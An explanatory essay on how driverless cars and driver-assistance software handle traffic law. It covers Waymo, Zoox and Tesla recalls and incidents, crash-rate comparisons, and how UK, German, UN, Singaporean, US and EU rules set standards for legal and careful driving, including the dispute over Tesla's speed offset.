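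Waymo's first known case of the fault occurred on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. Engineers found the cause in October while studying why their cars were passing more school buses, and Waymo updated the fleet between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board also reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the filing gives no figures.

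Violations continued after the update. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students on a road with two lanes each way and a turning lane. A Waymo coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop, according to the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car drove past before an employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

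Six vehicles passed that bus, five of them with human drivers. A car designed to copy the traffic around it, as Landolfi and Dragan proposed, would have had good reason to pass too. The Waymo stopped correctly, remained stopped while others broke the law, and went only when a person gave it the wrong answer. Illegal passing may have been common on that road, but it is hardly an informal norm, since buses carry cameras to catch it and the Austin school district issues $300 tickets.

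Austin's schools documented 19 school bus violations by Waymos, and Atlanta's documented six. In one Austin incident, a Waymo passed the bus "while the student was still in the road", the district wrote in a letter published by Government Technology. NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a new one on November 6, 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, to check whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

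### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's other 2026 recalls mostly concern things that human drivers seldom do. In the spring it recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads (*Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway*, 2026). In June it recalled 3,871 because they might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue "at speed", as NHTSA put it. Waymo had already restricted freeway driving, and it began updating the software on June 16 and resumed freeway trips on June 25, according to its NHTSA (2026) filing.

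The problem came back in the autumn, with eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, by Waymo's count. None caused a collision or injury. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that three taxis drove into an active construction zone, and that a day later another tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. It drove briefly on the shoulder until the officers blocked it. California's motor vehicle department then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway trips "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide.

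On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes and had no permanent remedy at the end of the month. The other, for which Waymo had completed an update on November 6, concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

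Overtaking a row of slow vehicles is normal on a freeway, and Waymo had taught its cars to go around obstructions in the city. A human driver would have recognised the police cars and understood why they were slow. Software that is more willing to pass therefore depends more on recognising exceptions, which Prakken had warned nobody can list in advance.

### Zoox and Tesla

Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, recalled 332 vehicles in December 2025 because they could cross the yellow centre line near junctions, or stop in front of oncoming traffic or across a crosswalk. It noticed the problem in August, when a taxi made a wide right turn into part of the opposing lane, and had found 62 such incidents by early December. None caused a crash. Zoox said that human drivers commonly make these manoeuvres but that the manoeuvres did not meet its standards. Turning wide is common but is not a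 norm, because it doesn't benefit the oncoming driver. Stopping on a crosswalk to keep a junction clear is closer to a norm, and it shifts the inconvenience to pedestrians.

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with about a dozen Model Ys and a company observer in the front seat. On the first day, a passenger filmed a car signalling left in a turn lane, abandoning the turn halfway through and driving into a lane for oncoming traffic. NHTSA asked Tesla for more information, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). The mistake resembles the wrong-lane errors in customers' cars and does not reflect an informal driving norm in Austin or elsewhere.

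A petition that NHTSA received on September 23, 2026 is harder to classify. The petitioner, who supplied three videos, alleges that Tesla's driverless Model Ys and Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel, exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency opened a review of about 1,000 vehicles on October 9 and listed no crashes. It had not decided whether to grant a full investigation when Claims Journal published *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

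If the allegation is true, the cars may have copied drivers who ignore the lower limit or failed to detect it. A school-zone limit usually applies only at certain hours or while a light flashes, so a car can read the ordinary sign correctly and still be speeding. The danger to a child is the same in either case. A car doing 20 mph that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 10 metres. At 30 mph, the same car would hit a child standing 10 metres ahead at about 26 mph.

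### Crash rates, and whether assertiveness made the cars safer

Waymo publishes comparisons between its crashes and those of human drivers on similar roads. By September 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, and it calculated that they had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). This implies about 185 injury crashes instead of an expected 1,026, or roughly 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8. The difference was larger for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026).

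The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made an independent comparison in July 2026:

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Crashes compared | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, reported in December 2025 | about 100 million | Serious injury or worse | 91% |
| IIHS, July 2026 | about 50 million | 1.28 against 4.06 per million miles | 68% |
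| Waymo, September 2026 | 271 million | Any injury | 82% |
| Waymo, September 2026 | 271 million | Serious crashes | 95% |

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported the IIHS figures, and Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported those in the last row of the table. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) noted that the IIHS result was less favourable in Austin. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Still, the IIHS and the company agree that Waymo's cars crash much less than human drivers, whereas Google's 11 crashes in 2015 could not establish whether its cars were safer.

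These figures compare Waymos with people, but measuring the effect of assertiveness requires comparing newer Waymos with older ones. Margines said that the more human behaviour had made the cars safer. Waymo has not published crash rates for each version of its software, but the totals allow a rough estimate. If the 91% reduction covers the first 100 million miles and the 95% covers all 271 million, the reduction over the later miles must have been about 97%. Waymo drove most of those later miles after the change of style, so serious crashes probably did not become more common. But it also changed where it operated, its hardware and many other parts of its software over the same period, and serious crashes are so rare that a few more or fewer would change the result.

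Crash totals are also weak evidence of how dangerous the illegal manoeuvres are. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the 25 school-bus violations that the Austin and Atlanta schools recorded. By the rule used earlier for Tesla's rolling stops, zero injuries in 25 cases is compatible with a risk of injury as high as 12% per violation. The true risk is surely far lower, but a fleet could drive hundreds of millions of miles with an excellent crash rate before a fault like this injured a child.

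The effect of assertive driving probably depends on the kind. A car that takes its turn at a four-way stop removes a source of confusion and breaks no law. It may also be hit from behind less often, if drivers were surprised by where the older cars stopped. A car that sets off before a pedestrian has reached the kerb saves a second or so, but it leaves the pedestrian, who has not agreed to the risk, less margin if they stumble or turn back.

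Good drivers sometimes drive more slowly than the posted limit requires. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children and a crossing guard nearby, and had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. A parent who knows that street might already have been driving at 10 mph, because children run out there every morning.

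## How lawmakers wrote the standard for automated driving, 2018 to 2026

A parent who slows to 10 mph outside a school at drop-off time is driving more carefully than the speed limit requires. Traffic codes require that kind of care only in general terms, so drivers have to work out what it means on a particular street. Lawmakers who wanted to allow driverless cars had to decide whether the software must obey the traffic code or drive as well as a careful person, who nearly always obeys the code but occasionally has good reason not to.

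The UK government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend legal reforms, to review driving law for automated vehicles. In their first consultation, in November 2018, they asked whether such a vehicle should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a crowd of pedestrians. The commissions called these "sample questions", according to Highways Magazine's *Driverless car consultation sparks debate*. Their broader question was when a vehicle should be allowed, or even required, to depart from the rules.

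### Pavements, speed limits and pedestrians

Reed and colleagues drew on the 178 responses when they argued for ethical goal functions. The commissions' own analysis, on the Scottish Law Commission's website, gives the counts:

| Should an automated vehicle ever… | Answers | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass? | 124 | 70 (56%) |
| mount the pavement to avoid a collision? | 124 | 64 (52%) |
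| mount the pavement to keep traffic flowing? | 124 | 46 (37%) |
| exceed the speed limit within the tolerance police allow? | 123 | about half |
| edge through pedestrians? | 125 | about 30 (24%), mostly with conditions |

Mounting the kerb to avoid a crash got slightly less support than mounting it to make way for an ambulance, probably because of speed. A car making way can climb the kerb at walking pace, and the bus operators' trade body suggested a maximum of about 5 km/h. A car avoiding a crash swerves. Transport Systems Catapult, a research centre, wrote that swerving would very rarely be the best course on roads with a 30 mph limit, and that the car's sensors might miss people coming out of gardens and buildings. Another respondent pointed out that hitting a kerb can burst a tyre.

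An outright ban would also have caused trouble, because cars have to cross the pavement to reach a driveway, and in some villages it is hard to tell where the pavement is.

About 60 respondents wanted no exceptions to the speed limit. The road safety council PACTS opposed letting software use the margin in the police guidelines, 10% plus 2 mph. It argued that the margin exists because speed-measuring equipment is imprecise and because police concentrate on serious offenders. Phil Goodwin, a transport professor, added that the margin allows for poor speedometers and lapses of attention, which an automated car should not have. The Crown Prosecution Service said that a tolerance in enforcement does not permit anyone to drive above the limit.

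About as many respondents would have allowed some speeding within that margin. Amey, an infrastructure company, imagined a car overtaking a 56 mph lorry on a two-lane motorway when a broken-down lorry comes into view in the overtaking lane. Amey thought the car might need to speed up to get past in time. If the car is doing 70 mph and must gain another 30 metres on the moving lorry before it can move back in, it needs about 150 metres of road. At 79 mph, the most the police margin would allow, it needs about 103 metres, even if it could reach that speed instantly. But a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops from 70 mph in about 86 metres. Braking therefore takes less road than speeding up, though it may surprise the driver behind.

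Transport Canada saw a case for letting automated vehicles go 5 to 10 km/h over the limit in mixed traffic, because differences in speed contribute to collisions. The Australian crash studies give little support for this when the differences are that small. The insurer Zurich made a related point about the A9 in Scotland, where safety improved after the limit for heavy trucks rose from 40 to 50 mph. But that change raised the legal limit rather than tolerating speeding, and average-speed cameras began operating on the road at about the same time.

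The public was more relaxed about automated vehicles speeding. The RAC, a motoring organisation, polled 2,201 drivers and found that 68% supported letting the vehicles exceed the limit, within the margin police tolerate, to keep traffic flowing. Support was 75% for doing so to avoid braking sharply where the limit drops, and 85% for doing so for safety. These figures are probably on the high side, because each question mentioned a benefit of speeding but no drawback.

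About 60 respondents to the consultation strongly opposed the idea of automated cars edging through pedestrians, and one called it a "crazy question". The consultation had described a car that edges forward "so that a pedestrian who does not move faces some chance of being injured", which made the idea hard to support. Charles Fox, who studies game theory in encounters between cars and pedestrians, did support it. He argued that if a car never poses any threat, people will learn to step in front of it every time and it will make no progress. The threat need not be injury, he said, and the car would hardly ever have to carry it out.

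Fox's argument is weaker than it looks because it leaves out courtesy. Trautman's robot got through a crowded dining hall because people made room for it without fearing it, and it went around anyone who did not step aside. Apollo Vehicle Safety, an engineering consultancy, drew a more useful distinction between creeping forward to encourage people to give way and letting the car touch someone. Google's cars learned to creep forward in this way at four-way stops. Still, some drivers deliberately cut in on cars with automatic braking, which suggests that some people will exploit a car they know will yield.

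Fox also reported informal talks with a carmaker that was interested in programming its cars to match its brand, which stands for "assertiveness and masculinity". Tesla's Assertive profile appeared two years after the commissions published this.

### Principles instead of a digital highway code

After reading the answers, the commissions dropped the idea of a digital highway code with a precise rule for every situation. They concluded that nobody could predict every situation and that it would be unrealistic to ask developers to specify how the car should behave in each one. They preferred a standing forum where developers and regulators could discuss how to apply vague or conflicting rules.

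Many respondents had wanted one set of road rules for everyone. Britain's insurers said that a separate code for automated vehicles would confuse people and harm safety. The RAC Foundation, a research charity, observed that people already accept a rough ranking of the rules, since a driver will steer onto an empty pavement to avoid a child. It argued that if this ranking needs to be written down, that should be done for human drivers too.

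The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission published their final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), after three rounds of consultation and 404 written responses. According to its summary, they recommended that a vehicle should count as self-driving only if it can drive "safely and legally" with nobody watching the road. They did not list permitted breaches, and left the forum to work out how to adapt the road rules, though it could only advise governments and not change the rules itself. They left ministers to decide how safe the vehicles must be because this was "essentially a political question".

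They also changed who is responsible for a breach. While an approved system drives, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for speeding or running a red light. The company that put the vehicle forward for approval is responsible instead. The commissions gave the example of a speed camera that catches a car doing 37 mph in a 30 mph zone. If the software was driving, the police pass the case to a regulator, which finds out why it happened and chooses a response, from an informal warning to withdrawing the approval. No fine would follow automatically, even for stopping in a box junction, which costs a human driver up to £130.

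This is nearly the reverse of the position with driver assistance, where the person in the driving seat pays.

### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adopted most of this plan. A vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it can travel "safely and legally" without anyone monitoring it, in the places and circumstances the approval would cover. The Act defines "safely" as to "an acceptably safe standard" and "legally" as with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

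The second definition allows a vehicle to break traffic rules occasionally, depending on how often it does so. But the Act also makes a single infraction grounds for the transport secretary to change, suspend or withdraw an approval without the company's consent. An approved fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would give the government a hundred grounds for suspension a day if it committed one infraction every 10,000 miles. The government does not have to act on any of them, so a ministry takes over the discretion that police officers exercise at the roadside.

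An infraction is anything the vehicle does that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, if a person were in control. Under the definition, "nothing can be proved about the mental state" of that hypothetical person (UK Parliament). That seems to exclude offences that require intent, such as deliberately obstructing someone. It may also make it hard for a company to plead necessity, since that defence depends partly on what the driver believed. Swerving across a solid line to avoid a child might then count as an infraction, and the company would have to rely on the regulator's judgment.

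Reed and colleagues point out that most small breaches by human drivers have no consequences because nobody observes them, whereas an automated vehicle records its speed and position, so even one mile per hour over the limit can be discovered. The Act lets the government demand those records, along with documents and interviews with the company's staff, to find out whether, how and why a vehicle broke a rule. The interviews may matter more than the documents when the driving software was trained on human drivers, because the company has no list of the software's conditions to hand over.

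The Act requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

The phrase has a long history in British law. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what one would expect of "a competent and careful driver", and dangerous if it falls far below. Courts have applied this standard to human drivers for decades without a list of what such a driver does.

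In mid-2026, no car could use the new system yet. The government cannot approve any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have accepted the Statement, and the section that defines an infraction was not in force on July 20.

### The draft safety principles

On June 17, 2026, the government published a draft Statement in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) that sets the standard at "careful and competent" and no higher. The department argued, mostly on practical grounds, that nobody had defined a higher standard in a way regulators could measure, and that one might delay the cars and make Britain's rules inconsistent with international ones. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence warned that a higher standard could make cars so cautious that human drivers around them became more aggressive.

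The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British fleets would be too small to produce significant results for some years, and crash figures are available only after the cars are on the road, too late to inform the decision to approve them.

"Careful and competent" still needs a definition. People in the department's public workshops found the phrase ambiguous but could easily describe how such a driver behaves, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving test as a benchmark. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This standard is demanding, but it has the advantage that examiners can sit in the car and mark its driving.

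The first of the draft's ten principles is that vehicles should follow "traffic laws and the Highway Code", including speed limits, signs and road markings. The fifth is that they should behave predictably, in ways other road users understand. These two principles could conflict on a road where many drivers exceed the limit, and the draft does not rank them.

The tenth principle suggests how the department would settle the matter. Anyone who compares an automated vehicle with human drivers, or uses data derived from them, should use drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted, and "follow traffic rules". The careful and competent driver is therefore one who follows formal rules even where informal norms conflict with them. Drivers who do 34 mph in a 30 zone are excluded from the comparison, however skilled they are and however many others do the same.

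The principle concerns how safely a vehicle drives, but its wording could also cover the recordings that companies use to train software. If it does, a British regulator would ask companies to select lawful examples, as Tesla did for stop signs. In the commissions' first consultation, 69 of 115 respondents wanted audits of training data to reduce bias and only six opposed them, though many foresaw difficulties. The carmakers' trade body objected that the data were secret and that regulators should judge results instead. Judging results may be enough for habits that software copies from the recordings, since an examiner can count how often a car speeds.

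The first principle also goes beyond the law in one respect, because the Highway Code contains both legal requirements, marked "must", and advice, marked "should". *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* describes a program that keeps this distinction. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher went through all 307 rules in the Code by hand and wrote 313 logical rules. The program receives the car's situation and returns a list of actions, each marked "must" or "should", and the car decides what to do with them. Most rules apply only in normal driving, and a separate set applies in emergencies.

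They also found that the code allows drivers to turn their headlights off at night on a lit street, even though a car that did so would alarm people. Here the informal norm is stricter than the formal rule, and a car can satisfy both by keeping its lights on.

The consultation closed on September 9, 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The industry group ITS UK, in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), called for no radical change and supported the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation". The department still had to publish its response and put a final text to both Houses of Parliament.

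### Germany, the United Nations and Singapore

In 2021, Germany allowed driverless cars in approved areas of operation. Its law requires the vehicle itself to comply with the traffic rules addressed to drivers. The lawmakers foresaw that this would sometimes leave a car stuck. A car that can continue only by breaking traffic law must first put itself into a safe state, normally by stopping. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", a qualified person elsewhere, and sends the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre if it would not endanger traffic.

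Under German law, an automated car may break a traffic rule only if a person gives permission each time. The law also requires the car to have an accident-avoidance system that puts human life first and does not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age.

German law leaves more to the person in the driving seat of a Level 3 car, who must take over when "obvious circumstances" call for it. The British commissions rejected this approach, reasoning that someone who has been told they can stop watching the road cannot be expected to notice such circumstances.

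The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe also writes vehicle rules, and countries that apply them can accept one another's approvals. Its 2020 regulation on automated lane keeping requires the system to follow the traffic rules of the country where it drives. A regulation covering all kinds of automated driving systems was still awaiting adoption in mid-June 2026. Britain's transport department expected it to take effect in early 2027 if it passed.

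The text, as the department quotes it, sets the general level of safety at that of "a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must also present a structured argument that the system is safe, have their test methods assessed, and report on how it performs in use. Traffic rules remain national, so a car that meets the UN standard must still comply with the laws of each country it enters. Supervised software such as Tesla's goes through a different approval process in the EU.

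Singapore's *Technical Reference 68*, a technical standard from January 2019, ranks the road rules, with safety as the primary objective and traffic flow as the secondary one. One of its examples is a car crossing double white lines to overtake an illegally parked vehicle. The British commissions admired the process behind it, which used a working group of developers and regulators under an independent chair. The approach resembles a rulebook, but a public body wrote the ranking, so developers do not have to invent their own.

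### The United States

Most American states simply require automated vehicles to obey traffic law. Texas and Arizona, for example, require a driverless vehicle to be capable of complying with the state's traffic laws. If the vehicle breaks them, Texas holds the owner of the automated driving system responsible, and police in Arizona can cite the company that certified the vehicle.

California also requires automated vehicles to obey traffic law, with the exception quoted in the first section for cases where safety makes a breach necessary. Unlike the British definition of an infraction, this exception allows in advance for a swerve around a child, but it does not allow a breach to save time.

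Until July 1, 2026, California police could not cite a car without a driver, as officers who stopped a Waymo in San Bruno found. A state law that took effect that day lets them issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine of its own, but the department can restrict or suspend a company's permit. Its 2026 regulations also let it limit a company's fleet or area of operation without a full suspension.

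This is close to the British plan. Parking tickets have given Waymo little reason to change how its cars stop, but a permit restriction would limit its service.

The federal government has not set a standard for obeying traffic law. In its April 2025 framework, the Department of Transportation promised to put safety first, remove unnecessary barriers and help companies deploy their vehicles. NHTSA then planned rules about the vehicle itself, such as how standards written for cars with human controls should apply to cars without them. The agency does ask about state traffic law in investigations, as it did in its 2025 letter to Waymo about school buses.

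### A broken-down van behind a solid line

These provisions set three different standards. The first requires the car to obey the letter of the traffic code, as in Texas, Arizona and, until a supervisor steps in, Germany. The second requires it to drive as a careful human would, which is the general standard in the UN regulation. The third requires it to obey the code except in listed cases, as in Singapore and in California, which lists one. Britain combines the first two by requiring the car to drive legally and as safely as a careful human would.

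An automated car might stop behind a van that has broken down on a two-lane road with a solid centre line, with a recovery truck still hours away. To pass the van, the car would have to drive about 30 metres on the wrong side of the road. At 20 km/h that takes 5.4 seconds, during which an oncoming car doing 50 km/h covers 75 metres. The automated car therefore needs to see at least 105 metres of empty road, and a careful driver would want a good deal more.

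| Situation | Obey the letter | Drive as a careful human would | Obey with listed exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traffic code lets drivers cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle; the view is clear | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The code has no such exception; the view is clear | Waits; in Germany, asks a supervisor | Passes | Passes in Singapore; probably waits in California |
| The code has no such exception; the car has stopped just past a bend, where traffic from behind may hit it | Waits; in Germany, asks a supervisor | Passes once it can see enough road | Passes under either list once it can see enough road |

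Britain belongs in the first row. The Highway Code already lets a driver cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle when this is necessary and safe, so an automated car in Britain can satisfy both parts of its test. How much the choice of standard matters therefore depends on how well the legislature wrote the ordinary traffic code. A good exception in that code also helps human drivers, as the insurers and the RAC Foundation wanted.

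The three answers differ in the second row. Waiting behind the van is safe, if pointless, so California's safety exception does not clearly apply, although a lawyer might argue that a growing queue is itself a hazard. A careful human would pass the van, and Waymo's cars in San Francisco do so on the grounds that drivers must not obstruct traffic either. If that reading is right, the law as written contradicts itself and the car has to break one rule or the other.

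German law keeps the traffic rule intact and lets a person approve exceptions, but this depends on that person being available and right. Waymo's remote staff were not available in the San Francisco power cut and were wrong in the Austin school bus case. A supervisor looking at a van and an empty lane has an easier decision, and the law forbids the manoeuvre if it would endanger traffic, but the supervisor sees only what the car's sensors send.

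Most of the differences seen in the van example disappear on a motorway where everyone is doing 75 in a 65 zone. A car that follows the letter of the law stays at 65. So does a car in California, unless its maker can show that going faster is necessary for safety. Singapore's standard also favors 65, because it ranks traffic flow below safety. Only the careful-human standard leaves the answer in doubt. Many American drivers would say that a careful person keeps up with the traffic, but the careful driver in the British draft keeps to the limit.

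## The European dispute over software that speeds, 2026

American regulators dealt with Tesla's rolling-stop feature only after customers were using it. In Europe, a manufacturer needs approval before it can sell a function. In its application for FSD, Tesla openly asked to let the software exceed the speed limit when the surrounding traffic did.

With the request, 27 governments faced the situation that legal standards for automated vehicles handle least clearly, a road where most drivers exceed the speed limit. FSD in customers' cars is a driver-assistance system, so a separate set of rules, written at the United Nations, governed it.

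### What UN Regulation 171 permits

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets safety requirements for driver assistance that both steers and controls speed. The car must continuously display the speed limit that the software detects. It may not exceed a "current maximum speed", which is either the detected limit or a speed that the driver has set.

A driver can set the car to exceed the speed limit. Where the limit is 80 km/h, for example, the driver may set 90, and the car will do 90 while showing a signal that it is over the limit. If the limit then drops to 60, the car must slow to 60 by itself, and a driver who wants to do 70 must set the speed again. The software may never assist above the highest speed limit in the country.

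Under the regulation, the system "shall not enable the driver to set a default offset" above the detected limit. A default offset of 50% would let the car in the example drive at 120 and then 90 without any action by the driver. Manufacturers may apply "technically reasonable tolerances", for instance to allow for an inaccurate speedometer, but must declare them. These provisions are in the regulation's original text. Tesla's application fell under a later set of amendments, but critics of the offset were still relying on the UN rules in September 2026.

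The speed rules followed an argument in a UN working party in September 2023, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS* (2023). Carmakers wanted drivers to decide how fast to go, citing traffic flow and the risk of software misreading signs. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit organisation in Brussels, wanted the software to enforce the detected limit unless the driver overrode it with the accelerator pedal. A researcher from the European Commission reported that roads with a wider spread of speeds had more crashes, and concluded that managing everyone's speed works better than restricting selected vehicles. France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the option that this conclusion favoured, and the working party adopted it over the objections of Norway and ETSC.

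Under Regulation 171, the software must also "aim to avoid disruption to the flow of traffic", but this does not permit it to exceed the current maximum speed to keep up with speeding drivers. The regulation separates what a system "shall" do, which must always hold, from what it "shall aim to" do, which circumstances may prevent. Keeping below the maximum speed is a "shall", so it takes priority over traffic flow, which is an aim. Censi and colleagues wanted engineers to write this kind of ranking into rulebooks.

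For lane changes that the driver confirms, another clause requires the software to assume that a car it cannot yet see is approaching from behind at the speed limit plus 10%, up to 130 km/h. The drafters expected human drivers to speed by about that much, but did not let the software do the same by default.

### Article 39

FSD did not meet several requirements of Regulation 171. Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, the EU's type-approval law, provides a route for new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer has to explain the conflict, describe its safety measures, and present test results showing that the technology is at least as safe as the requirements from which it wants an exemption. The procedure then has several steps:

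1. A national authority examines the application and may grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country.
2. Other EU countries may recognise that approval if they wish.
3. The governments vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population.
4. A yes lets the manufacturer offer the technology throughout the EU, and a rejection cancels the national approvals.
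5. After a yes, Article 40 requires the Commission to adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology.

The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), expected the last step to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the same technology. Ford had already used Article 39 for hands-free driver assistance on motorways, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

ETSC objected first to the procedure and later to the speed functions. In a letter to the Commission dated 30 April, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), its director Antonio Avenoso pointed out that Articles 39 and 40 together turn a vote on one company's product into a decision about future rules for everyone. The committee meets in private, so road safety groups and rival manufacturers have no formal chance to comment. Avenoso asked the Commission to hold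 public discussions first.

### Tesla's fifth request

Tesla asked for five exemptions. Two would let the car begin manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself, on highways and on other roads, without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel. The third would let it begin them while it was warning an inattentive driver. The fourth concerned cornering forces. The fifth would let the software "in certain cases" raise its maximum speed to suit the surrounding traffic, "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit".

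Tesla argued more generally that its neural network's way of choosing a path, "continuous probabilistic optimization", is incompatible with "rules-based, deterministic regulations". This is partly true, because a trained network contains no list of rules to check against the regulation and may handle the same junction slightly differently each time.

However, speed is the weakest example for the argument. Ordinary software can cap the speed at a fixed number, regardless of how the network chose it. Tesla's software already has such a cap, and the fifth request was to raise it. Regulation 171 is also less rigid than Tesla suggested, because its "aim to" requirements are meant for behaviour that varies with circumstances.

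### Two ways over the limit

European Teslas have two speed functions instead of the American driving profiles, which range from Sloth to Mad Max, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). *Contextual max speed* adjusts the permitted speed to the traffic, and the software decides when to use it. Drivers choose the *speed offset* themselves and could originally set it as high as 50%.

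Traficom described contextual max speed as a correction that adapts the car's speed to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. Tesla's request was broader, because it referred to the appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic and was not limited to cases where the speed limit was in doubt.

In practice the software will often be unable to separate the two cases. If the cars around it are going faster than the detected limit, either it has misread the limit or they are speeding. Suppose that it detects a limit of 80 km/h while the traffic does 95. Suppose also that it misreads 2% of limits, that traffic would do about 95 half the time if the real limit were 100, and that traffic would do so a tenth of the time if the limit really were 80. The chance that the software has misread the limit is then:

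(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 9%

In the other 91% of cases the car would be speeding along with the traffic. If the software misread one limit in five, the chance of a misreading in such cases would rise to 56%, and copying the traffic would be reasonable. In Tesla's tests in six European cities, safety drivers intervened at 68 of 3,539 digital speed signs, or 1.9%, so the lower error rate is probably closer to the truth. The speed of traffic is good evidence of the limit where drivers mostly obey it, but poor evidence where speeding is common, which is also where the function would operate most.

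The speed offset raises a ceiling. Unlike cruise control, the car does not simply drive at the chosen speed, because the software still adapts to the situation. In Finland, where the highest limit is 120 km/h, the ceilings would be:

| Detected limit | Ceiling with a 10% offset | Ceiling with a 50% offset |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 33 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 55 km/h | 75 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 88 km/h | 120 km/h |
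| 100 km/h | 110 km/h | 120 km/h |
| 120 km/h | 120 km/h | 120 km/h |

A 50% speed offset has the least effect on motorways, where the case for keeping up with traffic is strongest, and the most effect in towns and on two-way country roads. A car travelling at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone has 2.25 times the kinetic energy of one travelling at the limit.

Traficom reported two reasons for keeping the offset. First, the software sometimes fails to identify the limit correctly, and the car could then travel too slowly for the situation. Second, Tesla argued that a car travelling strictly at the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers were exceeding it.

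Neither misread signs nor concern about disrupting traffic makes a standing offset necessary. A driver whose car has misread a sign can press the accelerator or set a higher speed for that stretch, both of which Regulation 171 permits. Google's Dmitri Dolgov raised the concern about disruption in 2014, but the later crash studies give it little support for modest differences in speed. Traficom also noted that the offset makes deliberate speeding possible, and that deep-learning software may perform poorly in situations it was not trained for. Few careful drivers do 75 km/h past parked cars in a 50 km/h zone, so a network trained on their driving would have few examples to learn from.

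"Speeding is very common in Finland," said Jukka Juhola, a senior specialist at Traficom, who concluded that it might also become very common among people using FSD. Tesla cited the same fact as a reason to allow the offset. Juhola's overall view of FSD was positive, and Traficom did not dispute its safety benefits. The agency worried more about whether drivers could take back control in time and about overtaking on winding roads.

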